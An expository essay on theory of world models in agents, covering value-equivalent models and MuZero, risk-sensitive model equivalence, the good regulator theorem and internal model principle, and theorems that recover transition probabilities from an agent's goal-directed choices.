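The agent's choice depends only on the probability of staying in the first state. The second and third are equally good, since both lead straight back. Maximum likelihood gets the probability of the second state exactly right, and as a result badly underestimates the chance that *a* leads back to the first. An agent that plans with this model chooses *b* and earns an average of 0.625 per step. Fitting for value gives the second state a probability of 0 instead of 0.4, but keeps the probability of the first as close to the truth as the restriction allows. The agent then correctly chooses *a* and earns about 0.714 per step.

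The same paper compared the two methods in three small tasks. In Catch, which has 250 states, the agent moves a paddle to intercept a falling ball. In Four Rooms, which has 68 states, it walks to a rewarding corner, but one move in ten goes in a random direction. In Cart-pole, which has continuous states, it balances a pole on a moving cart. The team collected a million transitions by acting at random, fitted models with each method, planned with them, and tested the resulting policies in the real task. They deliberately limited the models' capacity. In Catch and Four Rooms, for example, the predictions for all states had to be mixtures of a set of patterns smaller than the number of states.

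When the team fitted the models to the value functions of randomly chosen policies, value equivalence did better than maximum likelihood in every comparison, and by the most when the models had the least capacity. It also did better in most cases when they fitted the models to value functions that the agent could represent, including in Cart-pole, where they used only five randomly generated neural networks at a time. These tests favour value equivalence in one way, because the team judged each model only on the task it was fitted to.

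### How many models are good enough?

Only a perfect model is value equivalent for every possible value function, but most of those functions are not the value of any policy. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) therefore requires only that a model give each policy in a chosen set its true value. Such a model is *properly* value equivalent for that set. If the set contains every policy that always takes the same action in the same state, then these policies have the same ranking in the model as in reality, and the best one in the model is also the best in reality, even if the model is wrong about everything else. Many such models usually exist. For instance, if the background of an image has no effect on rewards, the model can predict any background.

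A proper value-equivalent model may also describe impossible events. In one trained model of a 104-state version of Four Rooms, the agent often moved diagonally, although the environment allows it to move only up, down, left or right. The errors balanced out, so the value of every policy was still correct. The model would therefore predict the agent's path badly but could still be used to choose the best moves.

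But the guarantee can fail if we leave out even one policy, because that policy may be the only optimal one and the model may underrate it. Checking every policy is infeasible in a large problem, so practical systems rely on a small selection.

MuZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2019, is the best-known case. It learned to play chess, Go and Atari video games at what was then a state-of-the-art level. It converts the current position or screen into an internal state, then predicts how that state will change over the next few actions. DeepMind trained it to predict the rewards, values and choices of action that follow, without requiring the internal states to contain enough detail to reconstruct the screen.

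Grimm and colleagues showed that, for a simplified version of MuZero, reducing the training loss also limits how far the model is from proper value equivalence, provided its errors in value are reasonably smooth. But this limit applies only to the policy the program is currently following, and the guarantee of optimal planning requires equivalence for all policies. The researchers therefore stored some of the program's past policies and trained the model to predict their values too.

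Tests of this change used 57 Atari games and trained each version on 500 million frames per game, compared with 20 billion in an earlier MuZero experiment. The new version had a higher average score in 32 games, a lower one in 21, and the same one in four. In Road Runner the score rose from about 152,000 to 572,000, while in Wizard of Wor it fell from about 79,000 to 54,000. An overall difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time (*p* = 0.044). This is modest evidence that checking a model against more policies makes it better for planning, even on a fixed task.

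### When the right value isn't enough

Suppose an action leads half the time to a state worth 10 and half the time to a state worth 0, but a model predicts that it always leads to a third state worth 5. The predicted expected value is correct, so an agent maximising expected value will choose correctly between this action and any other whose value it knows.

A learner could easily arrive at this model if it has to predict a single next state and its training penalises the squared error in that state's value. Predicting 5 gives an average penalty of 25, whereas predicting 0 or 10 gives an average penalty of 50, even though the prediction is exactly right half the time.

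Suppose the agent's goal is now to reach the state that was worth 10. The action achieves this with probability 0.5, but the model puts the probability at 0. If another action reaches the state with probability 0.2, and the model is correct about that one, the agent will choose it. Its regret is 0.3 in probability of success, or a failure rate of 0.6 in the terms that Richens and colleagues use. An agent that has to pursue many different goals therefore has much less freedom to simplify its model.

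The model also misleads an agent that cares about risk. Suppose the agent scores each action by its expected total reward minus 0.1 times the variance of that total, and can choose between the gamble and a certain 4. The gamble has a variance of 25, so its true score is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, and the agent should take the 4. In the model the gamble has no variance and scores 5, so the agent takes it, with a regret of 1.5. Buchak's risk-weighted rule with *r*(*p*) = *p*² leads to the same mistake, because it also gives the real gamble a score of 2.5 and the model's version a score of 5.

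Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand (2023), in *Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, prove that proper value equivalence guarantees the best policy only for agents that rank policies by their expected total reward. The paper's simplest example has one state, where the agent chooses repeatedly between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0, and the second gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, always choosing the second action gives a total reward that is equally likely to be anywhere from −2 to 2. A model in which both actions always give 0 assigns every policy the correct value, but a cautious agent that plans with it has no reason to avoid the second action.

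The paper also shows that, for a broad family of attitudes to risk, there are environments where an agent with a properly value-equivalent model loses a substantial share of the highest possible total reward, wherever it starts. The more sensitive the agent is to risk, the larger this loss can be.

One solution is to require the model to give the right probability distribution for the total reward, not just the right average. Kastner and colleagues prove that this is enough for any attitude to risk. But fully describing a distribution can take infinitely many numbers, so in practice they propose matching only certain statistics, such as the mean and the variance, chosen to suit the kinds of risk the agent cares about.

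This would correct the choice between the gamble and the certain reward of 4, but it would not help with the new goal, because a model could still replace the two real states with a single imaginary one that gives a reward of 10 or 0 at random. The rewards would have exactly the right distribution, but the agent would not know that the action can take it to the state it wants to reach.

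## Does controlling a system require a model of it?

A model can be wrong about many things and still lead an agent to the right choice, as long as it gets the values of the agent's options right. But Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to have proved, in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, that an agent needs some model if it is to be as successful and as simple as possible. They thought their theorem would give brain science a theoretical basis, since a brain regulates the conditions that its owner needs to survive.

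### The good regulator theorem

The theorem concerns a system, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. Suppose the system is the weather, the regulator is an automatic controller in a greenhouse, and the outcome is the temperature inside. The controller can heat the greenhouse, do nothing or open the vents.

| Weather | Heat | Do nothing | Open the vents |
|---|---|---|---|
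| Cold | Warm | Cool | Cool |
| Mild | Hot | Warm | Warm |
| Hot | Hot | Hot | Warm |

Conant and Ashby call a regulator successful if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy is zero when the outcome is always the same. They chose entropy because it works even for outcomes we can sort but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawler's net. Entropy doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives the example of a thermostat that would count as successful because it almost always brings a room to 350°F.

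Suppose the three kinds of weather are equally likely. The controller opens the vents in hot weather and does nothing in mild weather, but in cold weather it chooses at random between heating and doing nothing. The greenhouse is then warm with probability 5/6 and cool with probability 1/6, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Shifting probability from a rarer outcome to a more common one always lowers entropy. If the controller always heats in cold weather, the greenhouse is always warm and the entropy falls to zero.

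The same argument works for any regulator that sometimes responds to the same state of the system in different ways that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is more common overall. A best regulator therefore never randomises between responses that lead to different outcomes.

The controller could still randomise in mild weather, because the greenhouse is warm whether it does nothing or opens the vents. Conant and Ashby regard this randomness as needless complexity. Without it, the regulator has one fixed response to each state of the system, which is all the theorem establishes. They call such a regulator a model because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping".

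### Why this is a weak kind of model

A regulator that has a fixed response to each state can have the same response to every state. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, imagines a golf green that slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole, whatever the angle of the putter. A golfer who always holds the putter at 63 degrees is a good regulator by Conant and Ashby's standard, so the angle of the putter counts as a model of where the hole is. Likewise, a farmer who covers the crop every night would count as a model of the weather.

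In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) adds that the proof assumes the regulator can see the system's exact state. A device that just copied its input would then qualify as a model, however complicated the system was.

Even with this definition, the theorem doesn't cover every good regulator. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some equally successful regulators are not models, and dismiss them as unnecessarily complex. But Thobani points out that a regulator with some randomness may be easier to build than one without.

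### What a limited memory has to keep

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two steps. The first replaces minimum entropy with maximum expected utility, and lets the regulator see only some data about the system. If two pieces of data give the system's states the same probabilities, the regulator faces the same decision in both cases and has no reason to respond differently. An optimal regulator can therefore work out the probabilities, discard the data and choose its action from the probabilities alone. But it could do just as well by using a table that lists the best action for each piece of data, without working out any probabilities.

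The second step gives the regulator a reason to keep the probabilities. It now acts in stages:

1. It receives data about the system.
2. It stores a summary of the data in its memory and loses the rest.
3. It learns which of many possible payoffs applies.
4. It chooses an action, using only the summary and what it learned about the payoffs.

For example, a farmer looks at the evening sky and leaves a note for a worker, who didn't see the sky that evening and will decide at midnight whether to cover the crop. As before, covering the usual crop is worthwhile when the probability of frost is above 0.2. Covering a hardy crop also costs 10, but that crop would lose only 20 to frost, so covering it is worthwhile only when the probability is above 0.5.

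| Evening sky | Probability of frost | Usual crop | Hardy crop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and still | 0.6 | Cover | Cover |
| Clear and breezy | 0.3 | Cover | Leave |
| Overcast, west wind | 0.1 | Leave | Leave |
| Overcast, east wind | 0.1 | Leave | Leave |

If the farmer knows that the worker will be tending the usual crop, two notes are enough, "cover" and "leave". If the worker won't find out which crop it is until midnight, the farmer needs three notes, because with only two the worker would sometimes choose wrongly. For example, if the farmer used the same note for frost probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and the worker responded to it by leaving the usual crop uncovered, the regret would be 5 on clear, breezy evenings. The farmer never needs to mention the wind direction when the sky is overcast, because it doesn't affect the probability of frost then.

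Wentworth's theorem generalises this example. It assumes the payoffs are varied enough that whenever two pieces of data give the system's states different probabilities, at least one possible payoff makes different actions best. If the memory merged those two pieces of data, the regulator would choose wrongly under that payoff. Keeping two pieces of data apart wastes memory if they give the same probabilities. The smallest memory that still allows the best choices therefore distinguishes two pieces of data if and only if they give different probabilities. The note only has to distinguish three probabilities when there are two crops, but it would have to convey the exact probability if there were enough crops to put a threshold between any two probabilities.

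The result depends mainly on the farmer not knowing in advance what the information will be for. A farmer who knows the crop can decide in the evening and pass on only the decision. The limit on memory keeps unneeded details out of the note. Without it, the farmer could write down everything about the sky, including wind direction, and leave the worker to work out the probability of frost.

The memory doesn't have to hold the probabilities as numbers. The farmer's three notes could read "cover either crop", "cover only the usual crop" and "cover neither". Each note gives the worker a plan for either crop, but anyone who knew the farmer's method could work out the probability of frost from it.

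*What Environment Properties Select Agents For World-Modeling?* gives a more informal argument in which limited memory also matters. An agent can rely on stored good responses to familiar situations if every new situation resembles a familiar one. In a varied enough environment, too many situations will be unlike any the agent has stored, even if its memory is full. The agent then does better if it can work out the environment's state and calculate a response.

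### Regulators with partial information

Wentworth left open whether the first step of the repair also works for Conant and Ashby's original aim of minimising entropy. An agent maximising expected utility can choose its response to each observation separately, but for an agent minimising entropy, the best response to one observation depends on its responses to the others. For example, if a greenhouse is always warm on cloudy days and always cool on sunny ones, its temperature is predictable on each kind of day, but the temperature's overall entropy is 1 bit if the two kinds of day are equally common.

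*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, proves that the result still holds, even if chance also affects the outcome. Suppose a regulator randomises between two actions after the same observation. Its outcome distribution is then a mixture of the two it would get by always taking one action or always taking the other. A mixture's entropy is never below the average entropy of its parts, so always taking one of the actions is at least as good as randomising. It is strictly better unless both actions lead to the same outcome probabilities. A best regulator without needless randomness therefore has one fixed response to each observation, and the same response to any two observations that give the system's states the same probabilities.

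The post describes this as a result about behaviour, so it doesn't show how the regulator works inside. The post also notes that in some situations the regulator could respond the same way to everything, so the golfer with the fixed putter would still pass.

One way to exclude the golfer is to compare a regulator with the best it could do without looking at the system. *When Bits of Optimization Imply Bits of Modeling* (2025) explains a theorem of this kind from a 2004 paper by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd:

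entropy reduction ≤ largest reduction possible without looking + information shared with the system

The last term is the average number of bits we would learn about the system's state from seeing the regulator's action. Earplugs reduce noise without sharing any information with it. Noise-cancelling headphones pick up the incoming sound and produce its opposite, so their action shares a lot of information with the noise. If a regulator reduces entropy by 3 bits more than any blind method could, its actions must share at least 3 bits with the system.

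The limit is often too loose to be useful. *Goal Directed Optimisation Requires Information* (2026) gives the example of someone who has to go out suitably equipped for the weather, when the probability of rain is 0.5. Staying at home every day produces a perfectly predictable result without looking outside, so the Touchette-Lloyd theorem can't show that a person who goes out with the right equipment 99% of the time knows anything about the weather. The post therefore measures how close the outcomes come to a goal. By that measure, someone who never looks outside can be right only half the time, so being right 99% of the time requires information about the weather.

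*When Bits of Optimization Imply Bits of Modeling* treats sharing information with a system as probably necessary for having a model of it, but not sufficient.

### The internal model principle

A room thermostat corrects the temperature only after it has drifted. One reader of the LessWrong generalisation objected that real regulation works this way, requires no model, and isn't covered by the theorem. Conant and Ashby thought this kind of regulation inferior because an error has to occur before the regulator responds. They observed that when icy air blows over a cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because the cow's nervous system responds to the cold at the skin.

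Control engineers do rely on feedback from errors, and in the 1970s they developed a more rigorous result about it, the *internal model principle*. Suppose headphones must cancel a steady hum, and their only input is a microphone that picks up whatever hum remains. Once they cancel it completely, the microphone picks up nothing, but the headphones must keep producing the opposite hum. They therefore need something inside them that oscillates at the same frequency. More generally, a controller that works from errors and completely eliminates a certain kind of disturbance must contain a copy of the process that generates it. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) notes that the classical proof covers only linear systems, in which the combined effect of two disturbances is the sum of their separate effects. For nonlinear systems, the result requires further conditions.

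Thobani examines a more general version by the control theorist W. M. Wonham. It assumes that:

- the environment's state determines the controller's state
- the full series of controller states would reveal how the environment started
- the whole system eventually settles into a set of good states
- while the system is in a good state, the controller's next state depends only on its current one

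The controller's states therefore match the environment's one to one, and the two change in step. This excludes the golfer, because a fixed putter can't match a changing environment. A reader of *The Internal Model Principle*, a post explaining the proof, complained that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. The author largely agreed, but replied that the interesting claim is that real controllers meet the theorem's conditions.

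### Can a rock model the waves?

Psychologists and roboticists have cited both results as proof that intelligent behaviour requires internal models. Thobani objects that even the stricter definition counts some things as models that clearly aren't, such as the suspension spring of a bicycle on bumpy ground that gradually levels out. The spring's length matches the height of the ground under the front wheel, and the bicycle meets all of Wonham's conditions. But the spring carries information about the ground only while the ground is pushing on it, so nobody could use it to simulate the terrain ahead.

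Someone might reply that a model's states have to match the environment's without the environment continuing to push them, but Thobani's second example meets this condition. It is a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. Either way, no later wave affects the rock. The rock is also slightly radioactive, and its steady decay makes it a clock. Its position shows whether the first wave was high or low, and its radioactivity shows how many waves have come since. Together these determine whether the current wave is high or low, so the rock's states, grouped in the right way, match the waves one to one.

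*Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* (2025) makes a similar point with two accurate clocks in different towns. The clocks match perfectly, but hitting one with a hammer doesn't affect the other. A model of something should normally change when that thing changes unexpectedly.

Thobani concludes that matching is too easy to achieve. A genuine model has to make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour, and the rock's states don't guide any behaviour. A genuine model may also need to run to some extent without constant input from what it represents.

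*A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) responds to this kind of difficulty by allowing models to be trivial. The theorem starts with a set of combinations of agent and environment states that count as good. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting points, the combination stays in this set forever. An observer can then treat each state of the agent as a belief about which states the environment might be in.

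Suppose a thermostat turns a heater on when a room falls to 19°C and off when it reaches 21°C, and the temperature moves one degree at a time. At the start of each step, the room is at 19 or 20 if the heater is on, and at 20 or 21 if it is off. An observer can therefore interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20, and "off" as the belief that it is at 20 or 21. If the sensor detects 21 while the heater is on, the thermostat switches to "off", a belief consistent with the new reading. Virgo and colleagues prove that every good regulator, in their sense, can be interpreted this way, even if it can't observe its whole environment.

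The theorem therefore covers the thermostat, but it also covers a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" never changes, however complicated the environment, whereas a detective's beliefs change with each clue. Virgo and colleagues don't offer a measure of how trivial a model is, and they stress that the beliefs belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent. They also reject Conant and Ashby's advice that anyone designing a regulator should begin by building a model.

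Wentworth's second step answers Thobani's objection more directly, because it changes the task as well as the definition. If the payoffs are varied enough, a regulator that ignores its data can't always choose well. Any two different memories also lead to different actions under at least one payoff, so the regulator, unlike the rock, uses everything it stores. But a memory such as "cover only the usual crop" is a plan, and Thobani asks for predictions. Even a note that gave the exact probability of frost would describe only the weather. The worker must also choose in a way that reflects what covers do in a frost, and Wentworth's theorem doesn't require this knowledge to take any particular form. Other theorems address that gap by extracting the probable results of actions from an agent's choices.

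## Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

Suppose a farmer wants to know how likely an old pump is to start when the farm's robot pulls the cord. The robot can't answer questions, but it is good at achieving whatever goal it receives. So the farmer could give it a goal that it can achieve in two ways, where the better way depends on how reliable the pump is, and see which it chooses.

Richens and colleagues use this idea to prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, meaning approximately correct probabilities for each action's outcomes. Their method works out the world model from the agent's policy and goals. By comparison, planning works out a policy from a world model and a goal, and *inverse reinforcement learning* works out a goal from a policy and a world model.

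### Finding the point where the choice switches

The robot's goal is to press a button and then pull the cord ten times. It succeeds if it presses the green button and the pump then starts at most *k* times, or if it presses the red button and the pump then starts more than *k* times. It has to press a button before it knows how the pump will behave, so its first action shows which result it is counting on. If the pump really starts with probability 0.7, the chances are:

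| *k* | At most *k* starts | More than *k* starts | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Red |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Red |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Green |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Green |

As the farmer raises *k*, a perfect robot switches from red to green at 7, and 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7. (It would also switch at 7 for any other probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, so ten tries give only a rough answer.)

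A less reliable robot may switch in the wrong place. With a failure rate of 0.5, its chance of success must be at least half the best possible. When *k* is 6, it can press green, because 0.35 is more than half of 0.65. When *k* is 7, it can press red, because 0.38 is more than half of 0.62. At 5 and 8, the worse button falls below this limit, so the robot must press red at 5 and green at 8. It therefore first chooses green at 6, 7 or 8, and the farmer's estimate will be between 0.6 and 0.8.

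The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent sees the current state and never chooses at random. Because the robot can always return to the pump for another pull, and has no time limit, its best possible chance of success depends only on the pump.

### How accurate the recovered model is

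A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order. With *N* tries the depth is 2*N* + 1, because the robot has to press the button, and then for each try it has to pull the cord and get the right result. Let δ be the agent's highest failure rate on goals of depth up to *n*. Someone who sees only the agent's choices can then estimate the probability *P* of any transition with:

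error ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))]

If the true probability is 0.5 and the depth is 51, which allows 25 tries, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.10 for an agent that always does as well as the best possible agent. The limit rises to 0.14 if the failure rate is 0.5.

The formula follows from the fact that the number of successes is usually close to its average. If the agent switches at *k*, then "*k* or fewer" and "*k* or more" must each have a probability of at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), which is 1/2 for a perfect agent and 1/3 for a failure rate of 0.5. A version of Chebyshev's inequality, which limits the probability that a random quantity is far from its average, then implies that *k* is within 1/√(1 − δ) standard deviations of the average number of successes. Dividing this distance by the number of tries gives the limit on the error.

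An agent with a high failure rate can still be guaranteed to have an accurate world model if the goals are deep enough. For example, an agent whose failure rate is at most 0.9 on every goal up to depth 501 must have a model accurate to 0.10.

The either-or goals leave the agent much less room for error than a single goal would, because for every transition, the difficulty of some goals depends on that transition alone. The agent doesn't have to do well on every goal, since the proof uses only about as many goals for each transition as there are tries.

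### Immediate goals and rare transitions

An agent needs no such model if all its goals are immediate, meaning that its next action must reach one of a given set of states. It only has to know which action is most likely to work. If the robot chooses the left pump over the right one, the left pump must be at least as likely to start, but both might start 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of a perfect agent with only immediate goals put no limit on any transition probability. Its choices would also be optimal in any environment where every action had the same effects.

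The farmer's decision about frost is also a single step, but it reveals a little more than a choice about immediate goals, where the agent only compares one unknown probability with another. Covering the crop has a fixed cost, so a farmer who covers it must think the probability of frost is at least 0.2.

Even an agent with deep goals may leave rare transitions out of its model. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the limit on the error at depth 51 is about 0.006, six times the probability. In a test with 25 pulls, a perfect robot presses green for every *k* whether the pump never starts or starts 2.7% of the time, because even at 2.7%, no starts is at least as likely as one or more. Richens and colleagues think it makes sense for limited agents to have sparse models that cover the more common transitions. But their theorem counts only the chance of success, not how bad a failure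 would be, and if the pump had a 0.001 chance of exploding, that could be the most important fact about it.

### Testing the method

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 random steps, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then estimated the transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone.

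Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's conditions, but the estimates were still good on average. With goals up to depth 50, the mean error was 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps and 0.034 for agents trained on 10,000. For the agents with the most training, the mean error fell from 0.066 at depth 10 to 0.034 at depth 50, then only slightly further, to 0.031, at depth 600.

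These agents chose actions using explicit models they had built from their training data. This is probably why deeper goals stopped helping, since the method can't extract more accurate probabilities than the ones the agent uses. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a model from an agent with patchy abilities, but it doesn't test the more surprising part of the theorem, that an agent trained without a model would acquire one.

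### Random choices and average performance

The theorem requires the agent's failure rate to stay below a limit for every relevant goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only that regret is low on average, and allows the agent to choose at random. Regret here is the share of the best possible chance of success that the agent gives up, so for a single goal it equals the failure rate.

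The main step in the argument limits how often an agent can bet on the less likely outcome. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8, and the agent succeeds if it correctly bets whether the event will happen. Always betting that it will happen succeeds 80% of the time. An agent that bets the other way with probability *w* succeeds with probability 0.8 × (1 − *w*) + 0.2 × *w* = 0.8 − 0.6*w*. Its regret, the shortfall as a fraction of the best possible success rate, is 0.6*w*/0.8, or 0.75*w*. An agent with a regret of at most 0.05 can therefore bet against the event at most 0.05/0.75, or about 6.7%, of the time.

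For any other event, let the *margin* *m* be the distance of its probability from 1/2. The right bet then wins with probability 1/2 + *m* and the wrong one with probability 1/2 − *m*, which gives:

regret = *w* × 2*m*/(1/2 + *m*) = *w* × 4*m*/(1 + 2*m*)

| Probability of the likelier result | Most wrong bets possible at a regret of 0.05 |
|---|---|
| 0.51 | No limit |
| 0.55 | 27.5% |
| 0.6 | 15% |
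| 0.8 | 6.7% |
| 0.95 | 5.3% |

Low regret shows that an agent knows which of two results is more likely if one is much more likely than the other, but not if the odds are nearly even, because the agent then loses very little by betting on the wrong one.

A robot that chooses at random may not have a clear switching point, so Nayebi adds up its probability of pressing red for every value of *k*, subtracts a half, and divides by the number of tries. The perfect robot in the pump example presses red for the seven values from 0 to 6, so the estimate is 6.5/10 = 0.65.

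Because the condition is about average regret, the result limits the average error over all transitions. Part of this limit shrinks as the number of tries grows, but another part is proportional to the average regret and doesn't shrink with more tries. An agent can have low average regret while knowing nothing about a few transitions.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, also allows random choices but keeps the limit on failure for every goal. The failure rate has to be below 0.5, because a robot that tossed a coin to choose a button would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker than for agents that never choose at random. For a probability of 0.5 and 25 tries, the error could be up to 0.18 even with no failures, compared with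 0.10 for those agents.

For those non-random agents, Cifuentes shows that simpler goals are enough. The farmer could ask the robot to bet either that the pump will start a set number of times in a row or that it will fail a set number of times in a row. If the pump starts with probability 0.7, the probability of three starts in a row is 0.34, of four starts 0.24, and of a single failure 0.3. A perfect robot therefore prefers to bet on three starts over one failure, but on one failure over four starts. From these two choices alone, the farmer can tell that the pump's probability of starting is between 0.68 and 0.72. With such goals, the worst-case error shrinks almost in proportion to 1/*N*, faster than the 1/√*N* of the original general bound.

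### When the agent can't see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent has to know if it sees only part of its environment. The answer depends on whether its goals are about the environment's true state or about what the agent observes.

Cifuentes still defines goals by the true states, and finds that the theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. A robot in total darkness can achieve the pump goal by moving at random, though it may never find out whether it has succeeded. With no time limit, it will eventually pull the cord ten times, so it only has to judge which button to press first, and that requires knowing the pump's probability.

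Cifuentes calls this result somewhat counterintuitive and suggests that it might fail if the agent had to be quick. It does fail if the goals are about observations, because if every state looks the same, an agent can behave perfectly without knowing any of the transition probabilities.

Nayebi studies goals about observations. Given its *history*, which is everything it has observed and done so far, the agent bets on whether a certain series of actions would lead to a certain observation, such as whether it would see water if it opened a tap. If the average regret is 0.05, and one result has a probability of at least 0.8 in half of the bets, then at most about 13% of the agent's bets in that half can be wrong.

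These bets don't reveal exact probabilities, because an agent that expects water with probability 0.6 makes the same bet as one that expects it with probability 0.9. Nayebi proves that even a perfect agent's choices on every possible bet of this kind can leave the probabilities undetermined.

The solution is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. Suppose there are ten lotteries, with chances of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%. A perfect agent that expects water with probability 0.62 prefers betting on water to the first six lotteries, but not to the other four, which gives an estimate of 6/10. For *K* lotteries, Nayebi proves that:

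average squared error ≤ 2 × average regret + 1/(4*K*²)

With ten lotteries and no regret, the typical (root-mean-square) error is at most 0.05. With an average regret of 0.01, it could be as high as 0.15. The recovered model predicts what the agent would observe, so it can't distinguish hidden states that would always produce the same observations.

### Which histories an agent has to remember separately

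When an agent can't see everything, it often has to rely on memory. Suppose the robot is in front of a closed water tank. In one history it saw a lorry fill the tank, and in another it saw someone drain it, but the tank looks the same in both. Opening the tap would produce water with probability 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second.

If the robot's memory merges the two histories, the robot must bet on water with the same probability *q* after each. Its bet is then wrong with probability 1 − *q* after the first history and *q* after the second, an average of 1/2. Regret at these odds is 0.75 times the probability of a wrong bet, so the average regret over the two histories is 0.375 whatever the value of *q*.

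Nayebi turns this into a general theorem. Consider pairs of histories that end with the same observation, each combined with a possible bet. Let *s* be the share of these combinations in which the agent's memory merges the two histories although they call for opposite bets, each with a margin of at least *m*. Then:

average regret ≥ *s* × 2*m*/(1 + 2*m*)

If 10% of the combinations are like the water tank, the average regret is at least 0.0375, so an agent with lower average regret must distinguish some of those histories. Wentworth's theorem about limited memory concerns agents that always choose as well as possible, while this theorem also applies to agents that make mistakes. But this theorem requires less of their memory. For example, the robot may merge two histories in which the probability of water is 0.6 and 0.9, because betting on water is the better choice in both.

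The same reasoning applies to lasting conditions that the agent can't observe directly, such as whether a well has run dry. If the condition reverses a confident bet, an agent with low enough regret has to keep track of it. Nayebi compares these memories to emotions, which also persist and affect behaviour across many tasks, but makes no claim about conscious experience. The comparison is only a suggestion, since storing a single word such as "dry" would satisfy the theorem.

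Two agents that do well on the same bets may also have to remember the same things. An agent's memory is *minimal* if it merges any two histories that require the same confident bets. Nayebi considers two agents with minimal memories whose regret approaches zero, and assumes that if two histories require different confident bets, they require opposite confident bets on at least one test. Both agents must then group the histories in the same way. They might label the groups differently, with one storing "full" where the other stores "1", but each label in one memory would match exactly one label in the other.

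The proof is short because low regret prevents the agents from merging too much and minimality prevents them from splitting too much. Nayebi relates the result to evidence that AI systems and brains develop similar representations as their tasks become more general. Minimality is a strong assumption for either, though, since a robot with spare memory might also remember the lorry's colour without affecting its regret.

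### Checking one transition at a time

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether any realistic agent could be reliable on every goal. Suppose a robot has 90% of the best possible chance of fetching a tool from the shed. If the goal is to fetch a tool seven times, starting from the same place each time, its chance is at most 0.9⁷, or 48%, of the best possible. Enough repetitions can push its failure rate as close to 1 as we like. Lu and colleagues conclude that if goals can be arbitrarily deep, an agent that is less than perfect at even one goal can't keep its failure rate on all goals under any fixed limit below 1.

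The proof assumes that the agent's action depends only on the goal and the current state, and that the agent handles each repetition as it would handle the task on its own. The result is consistent with the original theorem, which limits the depth of goals. But recovering a highly accurate model requires either very deep goals or very few failures, and an agent is likely to fail more often as goals get deeper.

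Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of each transition separately. The agent chooses between exactly *r* successes and exactly *r* + 1, rather than between "at most *k*" and "more than *k*". If the pump starts with probability 0.7, the chances of exactly 6, 7 and 8 starts in ten pulls are 0.20, 0.27 and 0.23, so a perfect robot prefers 7 to 6 or 8. In general, *r* + 1 successes are more likely than *r* when the true probability is above (*r* + 1)/(*N* + 1). The robot's choices therefore show that this probability is between 7/11 and 8/11, and the midpoint gives an estimate of 0.68.

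For failure rates below 0.5, they prove that:

error ≤ [1/(2(*N* + 1)) + δ*P*(1 − *P*)] / (1 − 2δ)

The table compares the two limits for a true probability of 0.5.

| Goal depth | Tries | Failure rate | Limit from Richens and colleagues | Limit from Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 25 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.019 |
| 51 | 25 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.055 |
| 501 | 250 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.002 |
| 501 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.034 |
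| 5,001 | 2,500 | 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.031 |

The newer limit is much lower when there are few tries or no failures, but at a failure rate of 0.1 it never falls below about 0.031, however many tries there are. With 2,500 tries and a true average of 1,250 successes, exactly 1,316 successes are still 90% as likely as exactly 1,315, so an agent with this failure rate can choose wrongly even that far from the average. In the original test, the same agent would have to switch its choice within about two of 1,250.

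Much of the newer method's apparent advantage comes from the looseness of the older formula. For a perfect agent, the two tests are about equally accurate. Richens and colleagues also give an approximation for reliable agents with deep goals, in which the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n* when failures are negligible. Lu and colleagues appear to use the same number in both formulas in their experiments, although it counts tries in the newer formula and sub-goals in the older one. This would make the older limit look about 40% higher than it should.

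The newer method also takes the transition's true probability as an input, and certifies the transition only if that value lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. It therefore can't discover an unknown probability with any guarantee. It is better suited to checking which parts of an agent's model are reliable in a simulator or where good records exist.

Without such a check, an agent that performs badly could mislead an observer. If a robot keeps taking a slow mountain road, the observer could make its choice look sensible by supposing the road is fast. Lu and colleagues prove that any model that makes a failing agent look competent must be wrong about at least one transition.

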